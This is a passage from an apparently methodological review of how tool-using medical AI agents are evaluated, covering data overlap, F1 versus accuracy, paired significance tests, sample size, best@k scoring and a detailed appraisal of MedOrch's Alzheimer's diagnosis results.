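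The memory is the new part of EATS. After each case, the backbone rates how useful each tool call was, without knowing the correct answer. When it gets a similar question later, it also receives the earlier calls, their inputs and the ratings. For GPT-5.5, the memory added 2.6 points, more than the tools did. Some of that gain may depend on the benchmark, because its 2,500 questions cover only 675 patients, so the memory may contain calls about the same patient. But a memory built only from other datasets still raised Qwen3-VL 32B from 64.0% to 64.7%.

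Li and colleagues give two examples of how inputs affect the usefulness of the image-analysis tool CheXagent. In the first, an 85-year-old man had an obstruction that made it difficult to insert a breathing tube. A broad prompt about several chest problems produced garbled output, but a prompt about dental prostheses and foreign bodies produced an answer that the agent could use. In the second, the agent sent the same X-ray twice when the question required a front view and a side view. With the correct pair, the tool gave a useful interpretation. The researchers call these examples anecdotal, but they show why a study should save every prompt and image that the agent sends, so that readers can distinguish poor requests from a poor tool. Very specific prompts are also risky, because naming a finding may encourage the tool to report it.

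Tools did much more harm in *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 107 tasks involving scans, microscope slides and reports. GPT-5.4 scored 60.7% with no tools, 31.5% when it had to choose among five tools, and 49.5% when the researchers supplied the right tool at each step. Across all 18 models, 64% of runs had errors in the format or handling of tool calls. The tests may also have given GPT-5.4 unequal access to the images. Some of the tested models process only text, so the agents may have had to reach the images through tools, whereas the no-tool test gave GPT-5.4 the images directly.

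### Training images, labels and other hospitals

A tool's training data can overlap with the test set in several ways. The same image may be in both. The test set may contain a different X-ray of a patient whose earlier X-rays were in the training data, so researchers should split datasets by patient, not by image. Or the patients may be different but come from the same hospital, with the same machines and reporting habits.

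The classifier in MedRAX was trained on the large NIH ChestX-ray, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest collections. A test on images from any of them shows how it performs on data from familiar hospitals, even if the exact images are new to it. Overlap between the tool's training data and the test data raises the scores of the tool alone and of the model with the tool, but not the score of a backbone that was not trained on the images, so it inflates the gain over the backbone. The comparison with the tool alone is less affected because both scores rise.

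Automatic labels can have a similar effect. For several of these collections, a program derived the labels from radiologists' reports. If the program counts "pneumonia cannot be excluded" as pneumonia, a tool trained on its labels may learn to report pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a faint shadow, and a test that uses labels from the same program will score those answers as correct. Labels from radiologists who looked at the images avoid this problem.

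*Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares six chest X-ray tools on data from different hospitals. CheXagent was the most accurate on CheXpert (78.6%) and MIMIC-CXR (80.8%), but it scored between 49% and 51% on ChestX-ray14, VinDr-CXR and RSNA. The test sets differ in how common each finding is, which may explain part of the drop, but anyone choosing a tool from the first two sets alone would have picked the wrong one for the other three.

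Gan and colleagues mark four of their test sets as "out-of-domain", meaning that they did not train their own system on them. However, three of the four use images from the NIH collection, and one of the six tools was trained on that collection. This did not obviously help the tool, which scored 44.0% on ChestX-ray14, the lowest of the six. Still, VinDr-CXR, which comes from Vietnam, is the cleanest test of performance at a new hospital.

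### The best tool and the ideal selector

When tools make different mistakes, a system that knew which one to trust for each patient could beat them all. Gan and colleagues define the possible improvement as a gap between two error rates:

gap = min*ₖ* E[ℓ(*pₖ*, *y*)] − inf*π* E[ℓ(*π*(*x*, *q*, **p**), *y*)]

The first term is the average error of the best single tool, where *pₖ* is the output of tool *k*, *y* is the correct label, ℓ measures the error, and E is the average over all cases. The second term is the lowest average error that any policy *π* could achieve using the image *x*, the question *q* and all the tools' outputs, **p**. The gap can't be negative, because always copying the best tool is one of the possible policies.

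This ideal selector doesn't have access to the correct answer, so nobody can calculate its error directly. For their charts, the researchers instead used a selector that does have access to the answer and counts a case as correct if any tool got it right. If the best tool is right in 80 of 100 cases and at least one tool is right in 92, the gap on this measure is 12 points.

That score rises with the number of tools even when they only guess. For tools that answer "present" or "absent" by flipping a coin, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.5*ᴷ*, where *K* is the number of tools:

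| Number of guessing tools | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a selector that knows the answer | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 98.4% |

If six tools answered yes-or-no questions by coin flip, a selector that knew the answers could pick a correct guess about 98% of the time, 48 points above any single tool. No real system could close that gap, because coin flips contain no information about the diagnosis. A large gap is therefore weak evidence that tools complement each other. Researchers can compare it with the gap for simulated tools that have the same accuracies but make their errors independently. The accuracy of a system that combines the tools without knowing the answers is better evidence.

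Gan and colleagues built such a system, called CSRL. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images, to consult the six tools and give a probability for one finding at a time. They rewarded it for accurate probabilities, with a bonus for being right when most of the tools were wrong and a penalty for being wrong when most of them were right. They also trained it more often on cases where the tools disagreed.

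They used seven datasets. Six test whether a finding is present: CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14, VinDr-CXR, RSNA and NIH-Google, whose labels radiologists had checked. The seventh has written questions about MIMIC-CXR images. The averages for the first six are:

| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image given directly | 72.9% | 0.257 |
| CheXzero, the best single tool on average | 74.7% | 0.510 |
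| Majority vote of the six tools | 77.6% | 0.528 |
| CSRL | 82.2% | 0.578 |

On these six datasets, CSRL beat the best single tool by 7.5 percentage points in accuracy and 6.8 points in F1, a measure of how well a system finds what is present. The paper's abstract reports these gains for all seven datasets, but they exclude the seventh, where CSRL's average score was 4.7 points above that of the best baseline.

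This study includes the essential comparison with the tool alone, and CSRL is more accurate. How much of the gain can be attributed to the trained model depends on the alternative. A majority vote, which needs no language model, achieves 2.9 of the 7.5 points gained in accuracy. A hospital could also choose the tool that works best on its own images. Compared with the most accurate tool for each dataset, CSRL is 5.4 points more accurate on average, with differences ranging from 10.8 points on NIH-Google to 0.2 on MIMIC-CXR.

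An ablation on three of the datasets limited how many tools CSRL could call. With one tool, it scored 78.6% on CheXpert, 81.6% on MIMIC-CXR and 50.7% on ChestX-ray14, almost exactly the same as CheXagent. It had apparently learned to call CheXagent, the best tool on its two training datasets, even where CheXagent did badly. With three tools, its average accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 77.8% with all six. The study didn't test Qwen with the same training but no tools, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement over the original model came from the training.

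### High accuracy with most findings missed

On VinDr-CXR, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an accuracy of 81.7% but an F1 of only 0.121. Accuracy can be high when F1 is low because most findings are absent from most X-rays. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of the system's positive answers that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that finds nothing. Suppose a test asks 10,000 times whether a finding is present on an X-ray, and the correct answer is yes 500 times. These invented counts reproduce Qwen's two scores:

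| | Qwen-like model | Always answers "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Present and found | 126 | 0 |
| Present but missed | 374 | 500 |
| Absent but reported | 1,456 | 0 |
| Absent and ruled out | 8,044 | 9,500 |
| Accuracy | 81.7% | 95.0% |
| Sensitivity | 25.2% | 0% |
| Precision | 8.0% | Undefined |
| F1 | 0.121 | 0 |

The model misses three-quarters of the findings, and 92% of its positive answers are false alarms. It is also less accurate than a program that does not use the X-ray. The real counts will differ from these figures because Gan and colleagues calculated each score separately for every finding and then averaged the scores.

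Accuracy can also hide an improvement. On VinDr-CXR, the majority vote and CSRL had nearly the same accuracy (93.4% and 93.5%), but their F1 scores were 0.409 and 0.482. However, F1 doesn't count findings that were correctly ruled out. It also tends to be lower where a finding is rarer, so F1 scores from two hospitals aren't directly comparable.

The rule for breaking ties also affects accuracy, because six tools can split three against three. The majority vote had an average accuracy of 77.6% when Gan and colleagues counted ties as "absent" and 70.9% when they counted them as "present". The tie rule involves no image analysis, but changing it shifted accuracy by 6.7 points, nearly as much as CSRL's whole gain over the best single tool.

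## Testing whether a difference is more than chance

An accuracy gain can depend on few cases. GPT-5 Pro diagnosed 16 more of 198 cases correctly with web search, and the OpenManus agent diagnosed 19 more of 214 correctly than Llama-4 in simulated consultations. A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large if the tool made no difference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends reporting a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, with every result (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

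### Comparing the arms case by case

Both arms should answer the same cases, so that neither gets the easier ones. Researchers can then sort the results into a two-by-two table:

| | Right with the tool | Wrong with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without the tool** | *a* | *c* |
| **Wrong without the tool** | *b* | *d* |

The tool corrected *b* answers and made *c* right answers wrong. These *b* + *c* cases, which one arm got right and the other got wrong, are called discordant pairs. The other cases don't help show which arm is better.

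If the tool makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to favor either arm, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In the radiology study by Wind and colleagues, retrieval corrected 27 of Ministral-8B's wrong answers and made 7 of its right answers wrong, so z is 20/√34, or 3.4. For GPT-4-turbo the counts were 8 and 7, so z is 0.26.

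An exact calculation is safer when there are few discordant pairs. Retrieval corrected 7 of GPT-5's wrong answers and made none of its right answers wrong. The chance that seven coin tosses all land the same way is 2/128, so the p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance alone) is 0.016.

A single case can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), Gemini and Grok disagreed on 23 cases, which split 17 to 6 (p = 0.035). In *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026), a study of what a second model adds to a first model's answers, one comparison also had 23 discordant pairs, which split 16 to 7 (p = 0.095). The evidence is almost equally strong in both, but only the first result is significant.

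The result can also depend on the version of the test. A common variant, the continuity correction, subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before dividing. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the corrected and exact versions are considerably less likely to detect a real difference than the plain formula. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that uses the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and the corrected version above that. Researchers should choose a version before they see the results.

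### GPT-5 Pro with and without search

In the AgentMed test of web search, GPT-5 Pro diagnosed 62 of 198 cases correctly without search and 78 with it. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.313 × 0.687/198 + 0.394 × 0.606/198) = 4.8 points

The gain would be 8.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 17.5. Because this interval includes zero, the gain would not be statistically significant.

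But both arms answered the same cases, so the test should be paired. Its z is 16/√(*b* + *c*), which exceeds 1.96 only if at most 66 cases are discordant, meaning right in only one arm. With the continuity correction, the limit is 58. The project page doesn't give the number of discordant cases. Based on the totals, it could be anywhere from 16, if search turned no right answers wrong, to 140, if no case was right in both arms.

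These two invented results both match the published totals:

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both arms | 50 | 32 |
| Corrected by search (*b*) | 28 | 46 |
| Spoiled by search (*c*) | 12 | 30 |
| Wrong in both arms | 108 | 90 |
| Correct without search | 62 | 62 |
| Correct with search | 78 | 78 |
| z | 2.53 | 1.84 |
| p-value | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| 95% interval for the gain | 1.9 to 14.2 points | −0.5 to 16.6 points |

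The gain is significant in result A but not in result B, so papers should publish both *b* and *c*. The counts also show how many patients the tool would harm, since search turns 12 correct diagnoses into wrong ones in result A and 30 in result B.

A rule of thumb can roughly estimate the missing number of discordant pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the difference between two models on a question usually has a variance of about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their accuracy. For 198 cases and an accuracy of about 35%, that implies around 46 discordant pairs and a z of 2.4. GPT-5 Pro's gain would then be significant if it were the only comparison. However, Wang's examples come mainly from mathematics and programming, and search might change more answers than the rule predicts.

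### How many cases a test needs

Before running a test, researchers can calculate how many cases it needs. Power is the probability that the test will detect a real gain of a given size, and 80% is a common target. The formula for paired results is:

n = (1.96 × √*D* + 0.84 × √(*D* − *G*²))² / *G*²

*D* is the expected share of discordant pairs and *G* is the accuracy gain, both expressed as fractions. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two screening tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*.

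If 20% of pairs are discordant, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 625 cases. Other combinations give these approximate numbers:

| Accuracy gain | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 7,850 |
| 5 points | 310 | 625 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 76 | 155 | 310 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. With 198 cases and 20% discordant pairs, a study has 80% power only for gains of about 9 percentage points or more.

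The share of discordant pairs is hard to know in advance, but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for it when two tests are used on the same patients. The share can't be smaller than the gain in accuracy, and it normally won't exceed the share expected if the two arms' answers were unrelated. For accuracies of 60% and 65%, the range is 5% to 47%. A pilot study on other cases can narrow the range.

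In the study by Liu and colleagues, a gain of 7.1 points on 862 multiple-choice questions was significant but a gain of 8.9 points on 214 simulated consultations was not, partly because there were fewer consultations. The smaller test doesn't show that the agent was useless, because it would have detected a true 5-point gain only about 30% of the time if a quarter of its pairs were discordant.

### Variation between repeated runs

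*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores differ between identical runs by running 12 agent setups ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A paper that ran each setup once could report a gain of that size by chance alone.

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words. Setting it to zero did not remove the variation, and it lowered one setup's accuracy from 31.4% to 20.4%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can alter the model's behavior.

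Variation was smaller in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tested agents that use tools to work with images. Over three complete runs, GPT-5.4's score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. When the LLM judge scored the same transcripts three times, the standard deviation was 0.8 to 1.0 points. Simulated consultations can add more variation because the model that plays the patient may also answer differently each time.

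Repeating the runs reduces this kind of noise but not the uncertainty that comes from which cases happened to be in the test. Miller uses invented but plausible assumptions to calculate the smallest gain detectable with 80% power on 198 questions, the same number as in AgentMed. With one answer per question in each arm, that gain is 13.2 points. With ten answers it is 7.5 points, and with unlimited answers it would still be about 6.6.

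Whether that remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the reader wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Enough repeated runs could settle which arm does better on AgentMed's 198 cases. A hospital needs to know which will do better on future patients, and error bars for that estimate must also allow for the choice of cases.

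Running 198 cases five times still gives only 198 independent cases, not 990. The simplest correct method is to average each case's results within each arm, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from the 198 differences. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which compares models with search on and off, instead uses a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that gives each question its own baseline difficulty. *DRBENCHER* (2026) takes the majority result of three runs on each question and applies McNemar's test. This is also valid, but it compares majority results rather than the accuracy of a single run.

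A useful check is to run the arm without the tool twice and compare the two runs as if they were different arms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, with two samples from the same model. If the two runs differ by 4 points, a 4-point gain with a tool is weak evidence that the tool helps.

### Several questions about one patient

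McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. ChestAgentBench, the chest X-ray benchmark, has 2,500 questions but only 675 patients. If a tool misreads one patient's X-ray, the model may get all the questions about that patient wrong. GPT-5.5 answered about 18 more questions correctly with the MedRAX tools, and that gain could come from around five patients.

Miller calculated how much this kind of grouping changes the standard error on three general benchmarks. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every question were independent. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The effect is greatest when groups are large and the results within them are similar.

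Researchers can allow for grouping with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw 675 patients at random from the 675 in the benchmark, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the questions about each patient drawn, with the results from both arms.
3. Calculate the accuracy gain.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gains is the confidence interval.

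The same approach works for repeated runs, if all the runs of a case stay together.

### Testing many tools and models

The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that one will look significant by luck. For 20 independent comparisons in which the tool makes no difference, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. AgentMed allows six comparisons of search on and off, for which the chance would be 26%. (The real figure differs somewhat, because all six use the same cases.)

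The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For AgentMed's six comparisons, the threshold becomes 0.83%. GPT-5 Pro's gain would then be significant only if at most 36 cases were discordant, fewer than the 46 estimated using Wang's rule. The gain is promising, but it would not be established if someone singled it out after seeing all six results.

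Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* applied it to four comparisons. The 17-to-6 split between Gemini and Grok had the second-smallest p-value, so its adjusted value is 3 × 0.035, or about 0.10, which is no longer significant. Liu and colleagues first used Cochran's Q, which tests whether any of several arms differ, and then ran McNemar's tests with Holm's adjustment.

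Researchers disagree about which comparisons to correct for. Chandrahas corrects for every comparison, including those a paper doesn't report. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* corrects only for its main tests and labels the others exploratory. That is reasonable if the researchers choose the main tests in advance, because otherwise they could label a comparison "main" after seeing that it turned out well.

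### Choosing settings on the test cases

Trying many settings also creates a multiple-comparison problem, even if the paper reports only one result. Suppose researchers try ten equally good prompts for an agent, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best prompt will score about 3 points above the average. If the arm without the tool had only one prompt, those 3 points will look like a gain from the tool.

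To prevent this, researchers should choose prompts, step limits and search settings on cases they don't use for the final result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests 2 to 5 cases for initial exploration, 70% to 80% of the cases for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final test.

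That split is impractical for a small medical benchmark such as AgentMed, which would have at most about 60 cases left for the final test. With that few cases, the test could detect only gains of around 16 points or more. Tuning on a different dataset would leave all 198 cases for the test. Both arms should also get a similar amount of tuning.

Liu and colleagues did only a little tuning. They used 20 pilot cases from the MedQA set to choose a limit of five reasoning steps for OpenManus, then reported results on the complete set, which probably included those 20. Any bias should be small, since the pilot cases make up less than a tenth of that set.

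### Scoring several attempts at once

Some papers combine several attempts at each case into one score. The best@k score, also called pass@k, counts a case as correct if any of *k* attempts is right, while majority@k scores only the most common answer.

The two can give very different results. Suppose a program chooses at random among three possible diagnoses. The chance that five guesses are all wrong is (2/3)⁵, or 13%, so its best@5 score is 87%.

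| Attempts | best@k | majority@k | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 33.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 33.3% | 0.002% |

The majority@k column assumes that the program breaks ties at random. Majority voting doesn't help a model that guesses at random, but it can help one whose right answers agree and whose wrong answers vary. It lowers accuracy on cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong. For example, if a model chooses between two diagnoses and is right 40% of the time, majority@5 is 32%, while best@5 is 92%.

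Real agents show a similar spread. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

A tool can raise best@k just by making a model's answers more varied, so the comparison can be unfair even when both arms use best@k. Suppose a model without a tool gives the same answer on every attempt at a case and is right in 60% of cases. Its best@5 is also 60%. With the tool, it has an even chance of being right on each attempt at every case, so its accuracy is 50% and its best@5 is 97%. The tool lowers accuracy by 10 points but raises best@5 by 37. MedOrch's best@5 scores therefore can't be read as ordinary accuracy.

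*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) takes the opposite approach and requires correct answers to be consistent over repeated attempts. If each question were asked ten times, a random guesser with five options would be right at least six times on only 0.6% of questions.

best@k is a legitimate measure of whether a system can produce the right answer at all. That is useful in programming, where automatic tests can often pick out the attempt that works. In diagnosis, it gives an upper limit on what a perfect method of choosing among the attempts could achieve. It could also describe a system that shows a doctor all five answers, if a further test can safely identify the right one. Such a study should also report how many different wrong diagnoses the doctor would have to rule out, and compare the result with five suggestions from the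 same model without the tool.

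## A worked appraisal of a published claim

MedOrch combines web search, text-to-SQL record queries and image analysis, and the example of the breathless woman followed its order of tool calls. He et al. report that it diagnosed Alzheimer's disease with 93.26% accuracy, compared with 89.05% for the best earlier system. To find out whether the tools produced the gain, a reader needs to check how the researchers scored the answers, which arms they ran and what information each arm had.

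The cases come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a study launched in 2003 that uses memory tests, brain scans and laboratory tests to follow older volunteers in the United States and Canada. The agent must classify each patient as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment (memory loss that leaves daily life largely intact) or Alzheimer's disease. Each of the 638 questions contains a patient's identification number and a random selection of facts, typically including age, education and some test scores. The agent can query the database, search the web, look up clinical guidelines, run code or have a program analyze the patient's MRI scan.

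### One attempt or five

The paper gives three scores for each of its two backbones, both OpenAI models from 2024:

| Scoring | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 84.95% | 88.71% |
| Most common of five answers | 86.68% | 89.93% |
| Any of five answers correct (best@5) | 91.22% | 93.26% |

The headline figure is a best@5 score, and random guessing among the three groups would score 87% on that measure. In a single attempt, the better backbone answered 566 questions correctly, or 88.71%, slightly below the earlier system's 89.05%. The 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 91% for the single-attempt score and about 88% to 92% for majority voting. Both intervals include 89.05%, so neither result shows that MedOrch is better or worse than the earlier system.

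A second version of the task splits mild cognitive impairment into early and late stages. MedOrch's best single-attempt score on this version was 86.38%, below the same earlier system's 87.63%. MedOrch exceeded that score only on best@5, where it reached up to 89.50%.

With o1-mini, the agent scores 29 more correct answers under best@5 than with a single attempt, but only about 8 more under majority voting. To get the rest, someone would have to recognize the right answer among the five. An example in the paper shows how hard that could be. In one attempt, the agent looked up proteins in the patient's spinal fluid, calculated a ratio, consulted guidelines and diagnosed Alzheimer's disease. In another, it started with the MRI scan and diagnosed mild cognitive impairment. He et al. argue that such alternatives give doctors useful perspectives. That is plausible, but testing it would require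 doctors to choose between the diagnoses.

It is also unclear whether the earlier system answered the same questions. Its score of 89.05% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 638, so it may come from another test set. But MedOrch's own 89.93% doesn't match one either, so the table may just contain an error.

### The missing arm

The paper has no results for GPT-4o or o1-mini without tools. The earlier system, ConvNext+GPT, pairs an image-analysis network with a GPT language model, so it differs from MedOrch in its backbone, image program and harness. With the same tools, MedOrch did 3.8 points better with o1-mini as its backbone than with GPT-4o. Neither comparison shows what any tool contributed.

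Hou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *AD-CARE*, did run the missing arm for a similar agent on 5,195 ADNI cases. They tested eight backbones, including these four:

| Backbone | Alone | With the agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68.64% | 78.73% | +10.09 points |
| GPT-4o | 69.74% | 80.40% | +10.66 points |
| Qwen-Max | 73.05% | 79.94% | +6.89 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.21% | 79.50% | +2.29 points |

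All eight backbones ended up within two points of each other, so each backbone's gain depended mostly on how well it did alone. The gain could come from the agent's tools, which measure brain volumes from the MRI scan, or from the diagnostic guidelines and example cases that the agent also receives.

These baselines can't be used for MedOrch, because accuracy without tools depends heavily on the setup. In *Can ChatGPT Diagnose Alzheimer's Disease?*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4-turbo 9,300 ADNI records without any added medical tools. Its accuracy averaged about 55% from cognitive test scores alone, with a standard deviation of 19 points over five runs, and 71% when the records also included brain volumes. MedOrch's backbones might score 55% or 85% on its own questions without tools, and the gain from tools would be very different in each case.

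### Test scores that help define the diagnosis

The typical question in the paper includes two scores. One is the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory and thinking with a maximum of 30 points. The other is the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), the total of a clinician's ratings in six areas, such as memory, orientation and personal care. The same ratings also produce an overall Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) from 0 to 3, which is less detailed than the CDR-SB.

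ADNI uses the same tests to decide which group a person belongs to. The protocol for the study's second phase, ADNI (2010), sets these entry requirements, with the story-recall limits shown for people who have at least 16 years of education:

| Group | MMSE | Overall CDR | Details of a short story recalled after 30 minutes (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 24–30 | 0 | 9 or more |
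| Early mild cognitive impairment | 24–30 | 0.5 | 9–11 |
| Late mild cognitive impairment | 24–30 | 0.5 | 8 or fewer |
| Alzheimer's disease | 20–26 | 0.5 or 1 | 8 or fewer |

If a question describes a newly enrolled person with a CDR-SB of 0, all six ratings must be 0, and the entry rules exclude both mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. An MMSE of 22 would normally leave Alzheimer's disease as the only possible diagnosis. In both cases, a model that knows these rules can answer without any other evidence.

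The scores don't always determine the diagnosis. Someone with an overall CDR of 0.5, an MMSE of 25 and poor story recall could belong to the late-impairment group or the Alzheimer's group, so a clinician has to judge whether the problems amount to dementia. The table also applies only at entry, while many records come from later visits. But *Diagnostic Cohorts*, a page on ADNI's website, lists the same three tests and clinicians' judgment as the basis for the study's diagnoses.

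This is a circular reference diagnosis, meaning that the correct answer depends partly on facts in the question. *Machine Learning-Based Multiclass Classification of Cognitive Stages Using Plasma Biomarkers* (Xu and Costen, 2026) measured its effect in 655 ADNI participants using AUC, the chance that a system scores a random person with a condition higher than a random person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

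| Information used | AUC, averaged over the three groups |
|---|---|
| MMSE, CDR-SB and a questionnaire about daily activities | 0.954 |
| Blood tests, a genetic risk factor, age, sex and education | 0.746 |
| All of these | 0.956 |

Adding the blood tests and other facts to the three clinical scores made no detectable difference. A standard machine-learning program given only those three scores also correctly identified an average of 86% of the people in each group. That figure isn't directly comparable with MedOrch's 88.71%, because the participants and the measure differ, but it shows that a program can reach the mid-80s on this kind of ADNI task without a language model, a brain scan or a web search.

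The circularity affects each tool differently. An MRI tool can add little when the question already contains the CDR-SB. A record query can add a great deal by fetching the score when the question leaves it out, so the measured gain from record access would depend on how many questions happened to omit it.

In the four-group task, the systems' unequal access to information is even clearer. The entry rules for early and late impairment differ only in the story-recall score, adjusted for education. If the database includes that score, an agent can look it up and apply the rule. Some systems in the paper's comparison analyze only brain images, so they would have to infer the result of a memory test from a scan.

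Doctors in memory clinics use the same tests, so interpreting them correctly is a useful skill. But a benchmark built this way can't show whether tools help detect disease that those tests miss.

### Answers within reach of the tools

ADNI clinicians record a diagnosis at each clinic visit, and MedOrch's questions give the patient's identification number and the date. The MedOrch paper doesn't say whether the diagnoses were hidden from the text-to-SQL tool. It says the tool can also retrieve similar patients as reference cases, which would be most useful if the tool returned their diagnoses too. Those cases could include an earlier visit by the same patient.

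One result suggests that the agent wasn't simply copying answers. In a separate task, it could query the database for a patient's other visits, but it predicted the patient's latest diagnosis correctly only 39% of the time. If that diagnosis had been easy to find, the score should have been much higher. The complete logs of the database queries would show whether the agent copied answers in either task.

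Some of the 638 questions may concern patients whose scans were used to train MedOrch's MRI tool, which would inflate MedOrch's score. The tool includes a neural network trained on ADNI scans, which scored 84.34% by itself on patients kept out of training. He and colleagues split the data by patient but don't say whether the questions concern only patients outside the training set. The network was trained on 80% of the patients, so if the questions came from all patients in proportion, about 510 would involve someone whose scans were in the training set.

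The MRI network's 84.34% is also the closest the paper comes to a tool-alone arm. MedOrch with GPT-4o scored 84.95% in one attempt, only 0.61 percentage points higher. The two scores come from different test sets, so the small gap isn't evidence that the rest of the system added nothing, but it makes a tool-alone arm on the same test set essential.

The questions may also not be fully independent. The records in Nguyen and colleagues' study came from only 1,480 people, an average of more than six records per person. If MedOrch's questions include repeated visits by the same person, the confidence intervals above are too narrow.

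### Predicting decline

The prediction task has 158 questions. Each gives a person's earlier diagnosis and some clinical information, and asks for the latest diagnosis.

In one attempt, MedOrch with o1-mini answered 61 of the 158 questions correctly (38.61%) and ConvNext+GPT answered 49 (31.01%). Guessing among three groups would give about 53 correct answers, so MedOrch's single-attempt score is not clearly better than guessing (p = 0.16). The difference of 12 between the two systems would be significant only if there were at most 37 questions that one system answered correctly and the other did not.

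The best@5 score in the abstract, 50.35%, is far below the 87% expected from random guessing because the agent often repeated the same mistake across its five attempts. Running it more times is therefore a poor way to correct its errors.

The paper also lacks the simplest baseline, repeating each person's earlier diagnosis. If even 40% of the people had stayed in the same group, that rule would have beaten MedOrch's single attempt.

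### Chest X-rays and questions about records

MedOrch was tested on identifying which of 14 findings were present in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Its average AUC over the findings was 61.2%, compared with 55.5% for LLM-CXR, the best comparison system, and 50% for guessing. MedOrch also had a higher F1 when every finding counted equally (25.5% against 21.1%), but LLM-CXR had a higher F1 when common findings counted more (35.0% against 32.5%).

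All five comparison systems are models built mainly to write or summarize X-ray reports. An ordinary classifier, trained directly to label findings, would be a more demanding comparison. He and colleagues mention one, CheXNet, in their introduction as an example of a specialist program that excels in its own area, but their results table includes no classifier of this kind. The systems' answer format may also have lowered their scores. If a system answers only "present" or "absent", its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, whereas a classifier's graded scores can rank patients more finely.

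The last test uses *EHRXQA* (2023), a benchmark that combines hospital records from MIMIC-IV with chest X-rays. Most of its questions ask for a fact rather than a diagnosis, such as whether a certain finding appears in a certain part of the chest on a patient's first X-ray.

| Source of the answer | Questions | MedOrch with o1-mini, best@5 | Template-based baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record tables | 108 | 78.70% | 83.33% |
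| X-ray | 69 | 41.67% | 46.67% |
| Both | 123 | 54.47% | 60.98% |

MedOrch trails in every row even though it gets credit for any of five attempts. (The X-ray percentages fit 60 questions, not the stated 69. On that assumption, the totals are 177 and 193 correct out of 291.)

The baseline also has an advantage, because four graduate students spent about two months writing query templates for the benchmark's question types. For each new question, the baseline finds the most similar examples made from those templates, and ChatGPT writes a query like them. With a fixed prompt instead of matched examples, it answered only 29.63% of the record-table questions correctly. A hospital with different questions or a different database would have to write new templates for the baseline, while MedOrch needs none. MedOrch's 78.70% on record tables is therefore respectable, although the paper doesn't report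 its single-attempt score, which would probably be lower.

*VT-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, shows how to find out where such a system fails by dividing EHRXQA into two stages. The first checks whether the model's database query runs, which is a weak test of retrieval because a wrong query can also run. The second gives the model query results that the researchers have already verified and tests whether it answers correctly, so it works as a full-information arm.

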